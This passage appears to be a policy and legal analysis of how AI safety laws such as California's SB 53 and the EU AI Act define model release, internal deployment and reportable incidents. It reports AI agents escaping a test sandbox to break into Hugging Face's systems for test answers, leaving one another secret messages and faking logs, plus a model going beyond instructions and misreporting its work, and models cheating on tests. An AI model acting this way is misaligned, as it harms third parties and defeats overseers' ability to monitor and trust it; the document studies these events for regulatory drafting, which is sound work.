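Microsoft later changed its account. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that, after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. According to the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

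Kokotajlo and Microsoft mainly disagreed about which model the test had used, and no definition of "release" could have settled that. The wording would have mattered if Microsoft had argued that a test isn't a release. Microsoft's own paper would have weakened that argument, because the paper calls the early version of Bing Chat a "limited release preview". "Downstream deployment" also naturally describes a partner putting a developer's model into its own search engine. But the paper dates from about a year after the test, and the board's rules in 2022 may have been worded differently.

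A developer that promises a review "before deployment" therefore needs a matching promise from its partners. OpenAI's contract could have required Microsoft to get written approval before any member of the public used the model, and to log which model answered each request. Those logs would have made the later dispute over the facts much shorter.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

GPT-4.1 raised a different problem, since OpenAI had clearly released it. OpenAI launched the model for software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. It also argued that GPT-4.1 added no new kinds of input or output, such as sound, and no new ways of interacting with the model,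 according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

The wording of the pledges gives OpenAI a good argument. The Seoul text covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) points out that the White House commitments were also aimed at frontier models. A model clearly behind the leaders falls outside the Seoul definition, even if millions of people use it.

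But this definition makes a poor safety test, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. OpenAI's own evaluation found that GPT-4o posed certain risks, although below the level at which the company would hold back a release. OpenAI later advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had passed that level.

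The timing is also a problem for OpenAI, which released o3 and o4-mini, with a safety report, on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. If "the most advanced models" means models that people can already use, o3 and o4-mini were not among them when GPT-4.1 launched. If it includes unreleased models, a company could exempt almost any launch by pointing to a better one it has kept internal. A drafter who uses a comparison like this should name the models to compare against and set the date of the comparison. California's computing threshold avoids the problem, because launching another model doesn't change how much computing power went into the first.

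### Three clauses applied to the disputes

A substance-over-form clause deals with labels directly. It could read:

> A model is released when people outside the developer can use it, even if the developer calls the release "experimental", a "preview", a "beta" or a "test".

A clause based on who can get access asks how people come to use the model:

> A model is public when anyone can use it without the developer approving them individually, or when the developer or a partner gives it to people who did not ask for it.

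A drafter can also set a limit on numbers:

> A trial is limited only while no more than 1,000 people outside the developer have used the model.

The table shows how each clause would have applied to the three disputes.

| Clause | Gemini 2.5 Pro | India test | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substance over form | Released on 25 March | Released when the test began | Released on 14 April |
| Who can get access | Public on 25 March | Public when the test began | Public on 14 April if any developer could sign up |
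| 1,000-user limit | Over the limit within days at most | Depends on how many people got the test version | Probably over the limit soon after launch |

None of the three clauses would have settled whether GPT-4.1 needed a system card, because they concern the kind of release and OpenAI's defence was that the model was not "frontier". A drafter could extend the substance-over-form clause so that calling a model "non-frontier" also makes no difference, but would still need a test for which models the duty covers.

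The substance-over-form clause is the easiest to add, and would have ruled out Google's main explanation. It causes little delay to real trials if the text exempts them separately. On its own, though, it treats a study with 20 invited volunteers the same as a worldwide launch. A judge applying it would also know to ignore the label but not what should count instead, so the clause needs a positive test, such as "people outside the developer can use it".

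The access clause separates Google's launch from a study with 20 volunteers. Its second half covers cases like the India test, where people could not have signed up for the new Bing because they didn't know about it. The clause causes no delay when the developer picks the testers, but it burdens small open trials. For example, a university group would have to finish its report before letting the first 200 applicants try a model. Preparing the card first would have delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro by at most 22 days, and probably less, since Google said it had already done the tests.

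A limit on the number of users is easy to check against account records, but it makes a trial less likely to reveal rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. If 1,000 people have ten conversations each, the developer has about a 63% chance of seeing the problem at least once. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 10%. With a very low limit, developers would therefore find more of the rare faults after the public launch instead of before it. The number of users is also a weak measure of danger, because ten skilled attackers may do more harm than a million ordinary users.

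The three clauses work better together. A trial could count as limited if the developer chooses the participants, tells them that they are testing an unfinished model, keeps their number below the limit and sets an end date. Any other trial would count as public, whatever its label. Requiring the developer to tell participants would have settled the India case without counting users.

The drafter should also set separate deadlines for the assessment and the published report. The assessment has to come before the public gets access, because it is meant to inform that decision. The report could follow within a fixed period, such as 14 days. A longer period reduces the pressure to rush the tests or the writing, but the public spends more time using a model whose risks it can't read about. A fixed period of any length would have prevented much of the dispute between Google and the lawmakers.

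### When a new version counts as a new model

SB 53 leaves large developers to explain what counts as a "substantially modified" model. Four kinds of change cause most of the difficulty.

A fine-tuned version is one that the developer has trained further, often on a narrow subject. In April 2025, Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that versions tailored for coding or cybersecurity might then get no separate results, although they can behave very differently from the original model. Measuring the amount of extra training doesn't solve this. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, but training a model to be better at hacking could take a small fraction of that.

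Adding tools can change what a model does without changing the model itself. A chatbot that could only answer questions poses different risks once it can browse the web, run programs and send email. A developer could argue that it has modified the product but not the "model". Journalists disagree about how to classify OpenAI's Deep Research, which TIME calls a tool and Nolan and Kahn call a model. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later.

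Longer reasoning raises the same question. If a developer lets a model work for ten hours instead of ten minutes, the model may solve problems that it failed in every earlier test. SB 53's computing total would not change, because it includes only the computing power used in training.

Removing a safeguard may only require changing a setting. Suppose an assessment found a model acceptable because a filter blocked requests about biological weapons. If the developer switches off the filter for one group of customers, that conclusion no longer holds for them, even though the weights are identical. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are in the same class but have different safeguards, which shows how much a developer may rely on safeguards when deciding who gets access.

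A model can pose new risks even if its version number changes only slightly. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it could go beyond users' instructions and give inaccurate reports of its work, according to *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (Kapoor, 2026). A rule that exempted "minor versions" might not have required those tests.

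It is better to tie the duty to the last assessment:

> A change is substantial if the findings of the last published assessment may no longer hold. Further training, new tools, longer reasoning and weaker safeguards count as substantial unless the developer has tested their effect and recorded why the findings still hold.

"The last published assessment" should mean the last full one. Otherwise a developer could compare each version only with the one before it. If each of five versions scores 4% higher than its predecessor, each change looks small, but the fifth version scores about 22% higher than the model the developer originally assessed. Anthropic's policy avoids this for public deployments, because its comparison isn't limited to the previous model.

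Developers may update a model many times a year, so this clause would be burdensome if every change required a full report. A short supplement should usually be enough. Google DeepMind now lists separate cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated between May and September 2026, so it no longer publishes only one card per family. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the 3.6 card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. That saves work, but a supplement should state which earlier findings the developer has tested again and which it has only carried over. The clause should also let a developer strengthen a safeguard immediately and report the change afterwards, so that paperwork doesn't delay urgent repairs.

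Each approval should identify the change it covers. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, describes what can happen otherwise. In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

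### Bringing back a withdrawn model

Withdrawal is often partial. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February but make no changes for software developers at that time. If it had returned the model to ChatGPT in March, this would not have been a new deployment under a definition based on third-party access, because outsiders had been using the model all along. It might have been a new deployment under a commitment that applies to each product separately.

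A complete withdrawal is harder to classify. After Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, no customer could use either model. Restoring access would make the models "available to a third party" again in the ordinary sense. But SB 53 requires a report only for a new or substantially modified model, and an unchanged model coming back is probably neither. That result is sensible after a power cut, but less so if the developer withdrew the model because someone had found a way around its safeguards, since the original report would then describe protections known to fail.

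The reason for the withdrawal should therefore matter, along with its length. A developer could restore a model without a new assessment if the model is unchanged, its safeguards are at least as strong, it has been unavailable for less than 30 days and the withdrawal had nothing to do with safety. Otherwise, the developer would have to update the assessment before reopening access. Suppose the developer in the invented history withdraws its preview on day 70, after a user gets the model to write working malware, and wants to restore it on day 75 with a new filter. Although the gap is only five days and the safeguards are stronger, the developer would first have to test whether the filter stops the attack, because the withdrawal was about safety.

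## Defining internal use and separating it from testing

A trigger that depends on outsiders having access has no effect while a model is used only inside the company that built it. This period can last months. Pistillo (2025) reports in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the first partners got it in April 2026. In the invented release history, the gap runs from day 10 to day 40, and SB 53 requires no transparency report during those 30 days.

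A model may also be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's private code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Stix and colleagues are most worried about a model that covertly pursues its own goals while the company relies on it to build the next model.

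Outsiders are unlikely to notice internal use, because it doesn't prompt the user complaints and research investigations that follow when a public product misbehaves. A duty that covers internal use therefore has to be based on facts that the company's own records will show.

### What counts as internal use

Small differences between definitions can change the date when internal deployment begins. Stix and colleagues' definition covers "access and/or usage", so a tester's login on day 5 might be enough. Kwon and Casper require both access and usage, and the system must also be performing tasks and generating value, so internal deployment begins on day 10, when 40 staff start writing software with the model. Their definition suits a legal duty better because it leaves out most testing, although "value" alone is a weak test because a company also benefits from finding a fault.

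Both definitions require access to be "exclusively" internal, which would be a mistake in a legal text. When the twelve partners get access on day 40, the model is no longer exclusively internal, but 1,500 staff are still using it with all their special permissions. If a law used either definition, a duty to control internal deployment would lapse that day.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) avoids this problem but doesn't define internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from "internal use", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The phrase "use it extensively internally" appears only in the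 separate requirement about reviewing assessments and safeguards.

Kwon and Casper treat "extensive" use as the threshold for regulatory obligations in general, but it is the threshold only for the review. Use by 40 staff on day 10 is internal use in the ordinary sense, so the company's risk management and its summaries should already cover it.

Another problem is that the company must summarise "any" assessment, so if it never makes one, it has nothing to send, although its own framework would normally commit it to making some. The review is also part of "the decision" to use a model extensively, but there may be no such decision. Kwon and Casper describe models that start as experiments and gradually come into everyday use as more teams rely on them. A company can prevent this by requiring a named person to approve each expansion, which also creates a dated record.

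The public sees little of companies' internal-use assessments. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish them, but amendments in September 2025 replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

### "Own use" in the EU

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers it. The main difficulty is that the Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let people use it. The Act applies to providers who place a system on the market or put it "into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

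Pistillo of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act covers most internal deployment anyway. The coding agent that staff use is a system because the developer has connected the model to tools and given it permissions. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so giving the agent to staff in a Dublin office would qualify. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. On this argument, the duties for general-purpose models apply from the day the Dublin staff start using the agent, even if no customer ever gets the model.

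Developers without European users might still fall under another provision, which covers foreign providers when people in the EU use a system's output. For example, a Californian company might use an internal model to design an experiment that its staff in Paris then run.

The contrary reading starts from the fact that the legislature wrote "putting into service" for systems but not for models. Courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 itself contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote: the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

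A developer would probably rely on that exception, but it may not help much. An agent that screens job applicants affects people's rights. An agent that writes code for the company's chatbot could be essential to the product, at least at a company like Anthropic. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive has put the share of its code written by AI at about 90%. The company could answer that its engineers would manage without this particular model. The exception is most likely to cover a model that only summarises internal meetings.

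Both sides therefore depend on the same recital, and under EU law a recital can help explain an article but can't override it. The narrow reading fits the text of the scope article better, but Pistillo's fits the purpose of the Act better, because under the narrow reading a weak model inside an internal system could face more duties than a powerful one. Pistillo calls the question open, and a developer with European staff would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

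The Act also has two research exemptions. The first covers testing and development before a system goes into service, so it exempts tests on a new checkpoint but not staff's later use of the model. The second covers a model or system whose "sole purpose", both when the developer builds it and when staff use it, is scientific research and development. Pistillo contrasts this with "product-oriented" research, which the Act mentions separately, and borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work on small quantities under controlled conditions. A model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault would qualify for the second exemption, but a general-purpose agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model would not.

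The comparison with chemicals is imperfect. Some pure science is done on a very large scale, and Pistillo acknowledges this, citing the Large Hadron Collider. EU data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. But even if "scientific" is read broadly, a model that also writes payroll software doesn't have research as its "sole" purpose.

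The Code of Practice doesn't settle the matter, because it applies only to models that the Act already covers. For those models, its signatories agree to assess risks along the "entire" lifecycle, and the report they write for each model must describe its use in developing or overseeing other models. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, regulators would mostly see the company's high-level framework, because the detailed report is due only when a model is placed on the market. That is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of Pistillo's argument, under which most internal models count as placed on the market.

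The table applies these definitions to the invented history, assuming that the staff in Dublin join on day 25.

| Text | What starts it | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stix and colleagues | Access or usage inside the developer | 10, or earlier if testers count |
| Kwon and Casper | Access and usage for real tasks | 10 |
| SB 53, "internal use" | Undefined | 10 on the ordinary meaning |
| SB 53, "use it extensively internally" | Undefined | Probably between 10 and 25 |
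| EU AI Act, Pistillo's reading | Own use of a system in the EU | 25 |
| EU AI Act, narrow reading | First supply of the model on the EU market | 40 or 60, depending on where the partners are |

A drafter who wants to cover internal use should say so in the operative text rather than in a preamble, and should use the same verb for models and systems.

### Measuring "extensively"

Counting the staff who have access is the simplest way to set a threshold for "extensively", because a company can check the number in its login records on any day. But headcount doesn't measure how much work the model does. A company could automate a whole department through a single account, which would count as one user.

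The share of the company's code that the model writes is closer to what most people mean by reliance, but it is easy to dispute. If one model drafts a function, another corrects it and an engineer rewrites half, the company can credit any of them. Where AI already writes nine-tenths of the code, a new model might pass a 20% threshold in its first week by replacing the old one. The measure also misses models that write little code but review security alerts or choose which experiments to run.

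A model's permissions are a better guide to danger than its number of users. A model that can change live software, start a training run or switch off its own monitoring can do serious damage even if only one person uses it. Access settings normally record only what the company has granted, not what the model can reach through a careless colleague or a software flaw. A rule that requires human approval for each change also achieves little if one engineer approves 300 changes an hour.

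Hours of unsupervised running indicate how much the model does without anyone in a position to stop it. But "unsupervised" is hard to define, since an engineer may glance at the screen twice a day, or a second AI system may be watching the first. Drafters also have to specify how to add up the hours, because 1,000 agents running for an hour each could count as one hour or 1,000. Even then, a faster model gets more done in the same time.

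Kwon and Casper describe the general trade-off. Tests based on what a system does are well aimed but depend on the company's own account, while mechanical limits, such as the total computing power spent on running the model, are easier to verify but may not follow the risk. Combining measures reduces the problem, because a company would have to stay below all of them:

> Internal use is extensive from the first day on which any of these conditions is met: (a) the model can change live software, a training run or its own monitoring without a person approving each change; (b) more than 200 people can use the model for the company's work; or (c) all copies of the model combined run for more than 1,000 hours in a week with no person following their actions.

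If each of the 40 engineers in the invented history leaves three agents running for ten hours on the night of day 10, that makes 1,200 hours, so use is extensive almost immediately. If the engineers instead watch their agents and approve every change, use becomes extensive when the 201st person gets access, some time before day 25. The thresholds of 200 people and 1,000 hours are illustrations, and a company with 80 employees would need lower ones.

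Current company frameworks mostly do not measure use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for internal models depend on the risk a model poses, regardless of how many staff use it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as Pistillo quotes it, set a threshold at the point where a model can, at a comparable cost, "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI.

This is partly reasonable, because a weak model used by everyone may matter less than a strong one used by ten people. But these triggers apply only after the company reaches a conclusion about the model, and staff can rely on it heavily before then. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their approach to extensive internal use, so a company could set its own numerical threshold in its framework. It would then have to comply with that threshold, which may explain why companies prefer general language.

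### When a test becomes use

An engineer who uses a new model to fix a real fault is both doing the company's work and learning how good the model is, so asking for the main purpose leads to the same arguments as it does with partners. It is easier to ask what happens to the output. If the engineer compares the model's fix with a known answer and then discards the fix, the company is testing the model. If the fix goes into the company's software, the company is using the model, even if the engineer also fills in an evaluation form. The software's change history will usually show when the fix went in.

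SB 53 gives some support for separating internal use from testing. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate sources of risk, which suggests that "use" doesn't include everything a developer does with a model. But the duty to manage risk from internal use expressly includes a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which can happen as easily during a test as during ordinary work. Kwon and Casper suggest avoiding the question by applying duties whenever a system does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The last condition would cover many tests, because testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

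### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI test harmed another company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and another was unreleased.

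SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI knew by 21 July, so a report would have been due by 5 August if this was such an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe as the law defines it, and no such harm occurred. Amendments in September 2025 had narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm.

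The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk and happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

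Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies depends on what "this behavior" refers to. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skill on a set task, not an attack on a real company. The text supports their reading, because "this behavior" refers back to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, and a test of hacking skill is not designed to produce that. The exclusion makes sense for a test in which researchers tempt a model to lie to them and record whether it does.

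OpenAI could reply that "context" is a broad word. OpenAI had removed safeguards and told the models to break through security, so it had invited them to subvert some controls. But the models were supposed to attack the targets in the test, not the barriers OpenAI had put around it. Even if the test counted as the right kind of evaluation, it is doubtful that the models were still within its context once they were inside another company's servers. The statute doesn't say whether the context of a test ends at the edge of the test environment or continues until the developer stops the run.

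The other conditions are harder to meet. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide their actions. In late August, an independent report by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring is a very clear case of a deceptive technique.

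Arnold and Llerena consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the most difficult condition, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. The Attorney General could respond that the condition concerns risk rather than harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the incident involved both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and stealing an answer sheet is far from creating such a risk. The law also sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

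California's emergency office decided that the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", and the office later said that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Snow spoke before the report on the faked logs came out. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, described the reporting duty as covering death, injury and damage over $1 billion, but left out the category for deception. The office's view doesn't bind a court, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

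State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill's rules on use exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so the coverage would apparently have had to come from its other provisions.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer doesn't have to report until it has established facts such as whether a model deceived it or how much the risk has grown. Nobody can establish those facts without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. In this case the public learned about the logs only because OpenAI gave outsiders access, and the outsiders agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The logs they examined covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

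The incident also shows the limits of the line between testing and use. It is a reasonable way to decide when a company owes a risk report, because reporting on every checkpoint would be a heavy burden for little benefit. It is a bad way to decide whether an accident counts, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether OpenAI was testing its models or using them. An incident clause could deal with this directly:

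> An incident counts whether it happens in training, testing or use. The only exception is behaviour that a test was designed to produce and whose effects stay inside the systems set aside for that test.

Under this clause, the exception would have ended when the models left the test environment, before they reached Hugging Face. Deception that researchers deliberately provoked in a closed test would remain exempt, but unexpected cheating in such a test would not. Developers could therefore have to file many reports, since METR has found that models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tasks. Requiring the incident to be serious would remove most of these reports, and the developer could list the rest in its quarterly summary.

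The same summary covers risk from "internal use", so a developer that regards testing as separate could leave out a test that went wrong. A drafter can prevent this by writing "internal use or testing" in the duties about accidents and oversight, and "internal use" alone in the duties about publication. The duties should also cover each configuration of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, but the version in the test had fewer safeguards than the one customers had.

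### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct "that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it supported only after the governor signed it.

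Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new costs could create a "moat" around established developers, although he also thought the protections might be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, recalls that OpenAI had warned the governor a year earlier that early-stage teams often can't absorb such costs. This objection would be weaker if the amendment applied only to large developers, as most of SB 53's duties do. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit noted that the request let OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down, as it did that month when it paused some work on its Astra model.

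Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's account of its past support for the law "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

The proposed wording would cover a repeat of the July incident but could miss others. A model that deleted a hospital's records without reading them might not have compromised anything confidential. A model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring would harm no third party, even though SB 53's rules on internal use specifically address that danger. The definition of a reportable incident would also have to change, because a duty to monitor doesn't oblige the developer to tell anyone what it finds.

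The request came in the last days of the legislative session. The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether any amendment could pass in time, and none seems to have passed. In late October, lawmakers were still questioning AI executives and calling for "comprehensive" safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 10 November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that California still needs to get enough information about serious incidents to the government. OpenAI could write the monitoring and reporting it asked for into its own framework without waiting for the legislature, and SB 53 would then require it to comply.

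## Writing the conditions and thresholds attached to a trigger

Many triggers combine an event, such as internal use, with a condition about the model, such as a dangerous level of skill at hacking. In an early test of SB 53, the disagreement was over such a condition, specifically whether the safeguards for an OpenAI model depended on one capability or on two. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had released the model or that its staff were using it.

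### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that level in a table with separate columns for the capability, its risks and the safeguards. A model has High capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One entry in the safeguards column, which refers to Appendix C.2, requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work.

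According to the risk column, a model that could get past OpenAI's technical restrictions might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The quoted phrase caused the trouble. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by not putting the misalignment safeguards in place. The group read the framework as requiring those safeguards for any model with High cyber capability.

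OpenAI had tried to deal with this at launch, in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. In Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), a spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

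Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and accused OpenAI of blaming the criteria instead of admitting it hadn't followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only retrospectively. The system card says this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the duty applied, OpenAI had probably not met it.

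OpenAI now names a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework for SB 53. That document came out only in May, so OpenAI could not easily say in February that the Preparedness Framework was the wrong one.

### One condition or two

The Midas Project read the condition as High cyber capability alone, while OpenAI read it as High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy. Appendix C.2, which the safeguards entry cites, suggests a third reading. It lists claims that a developer can establish to meet the misalignment standard, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. On that reading, High cyber capability alone triggers the duty, and the developer can satisfy it by proving that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

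| What the developer knows | Condition is A | Condition is A and B | Condition is A, but proof of no B is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, and autonomous | Safeguards due | Safeguards due | Safeguards due |
| High, and shown not to be autonomous | Safeguards due | Nothing due | Duty met |
| High, autonomy unknown | Safeguards due | Depends on who must prove B | Safeguards due |
| Not High | Nothing due | Nothing due | Nothing due |

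The ordinary meaning of the safeguards column favours the Midas Project's reading. The drafters put other conditions in that column, including "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", so they could have added one about autonomy but didn't.

OpenAI's best argument is that a safeguard exists to deal with a risk. The column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only risk from a misaligned model in that row is the one introduced by "in conjunction with". A second table in the framework also supports OpenAI's reading. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any of the categories the company tracks, which seems to be a rule for models with both long-range autonomy and one of those capabilities. But if the second table already covers those models, the entry in the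 first table adds very little, and courts prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect.

The appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. It treats proof that a model lacks autonomy as a way to meet the duty, but no developer would need that proof if the duty never arose for such a model. The appendix is only illustrative, so this isn't conclusive, but the reading it suggests fits the whole document better than either side's. That reading is also fairly generous to OpenAI, which could have avoided the other safeguards by producing good evidence that its model lacked autonomy.

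The appendix describes tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously", but OpenAI didn't have that evidence. According to its system card, the company had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had to "lean on proxy evaluations", such as a benchmark of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line. The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find new results after "tens of hours of analysis". That doesn't prove the model could run a cyberattack without direction, but it makes it less certain that the model lacks autonomy.

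The two conditions, High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, also overlap. One way for a model to reach High is to automate a cyber operation from end to end, and a model that can do this comes very close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model had reached High in this way, yet concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the text unambiguous but argued that OpenAI would lose even on its own reading. OpenAI had treated the model as High on A because it could not rule A out, so it should have done the same with B. This is the best criticism of OpenAI's position, because it doesn't depend on a phrase's position in a table. Mowshowitz also thought the result unfair, since the law would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and admitting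 it had not met them.

OpenAI's statement of what it meant would carry limited weight in a contract case, because readers of the framework had no reason to know of that intention before February. By calling the text ambiguous, OpenAI also made it easier for a court to apply the rule that ambiguous text is read against its drafter. The good-faith defence in SB 53 would cover only what OpenAI said about the missing safeguards, not the missing safeguards themselves.

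A drafter who wants both conditions should number them in the sentence that creates the duty:

> The developer must apply the misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use if the model has both (a) High cyber capability and (b) long-range autonomy.

The drafter can explain the risk elsewhere and state that the explanation doesn't limit the duty. If the drafter prefers the appendix's approach, "unless the developer has shown that the model lacks long-range autonomy" should replace condition (b). The duty would then apply even when nobody knows whether the model has long-range autonomy. Under either version, "large-scale" would need a number, and the clock would start when staff begin using the model rather than at the launch on 5 February.

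### What happened after February

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Its later public action followed the Hugging Face incident. At the end of September, it served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of an ongoing investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

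California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports allegations of deceptive safety claims. The suit may never settle the February dispute, because a court can decide whether OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance without deciding what "in conjunction with" meant.

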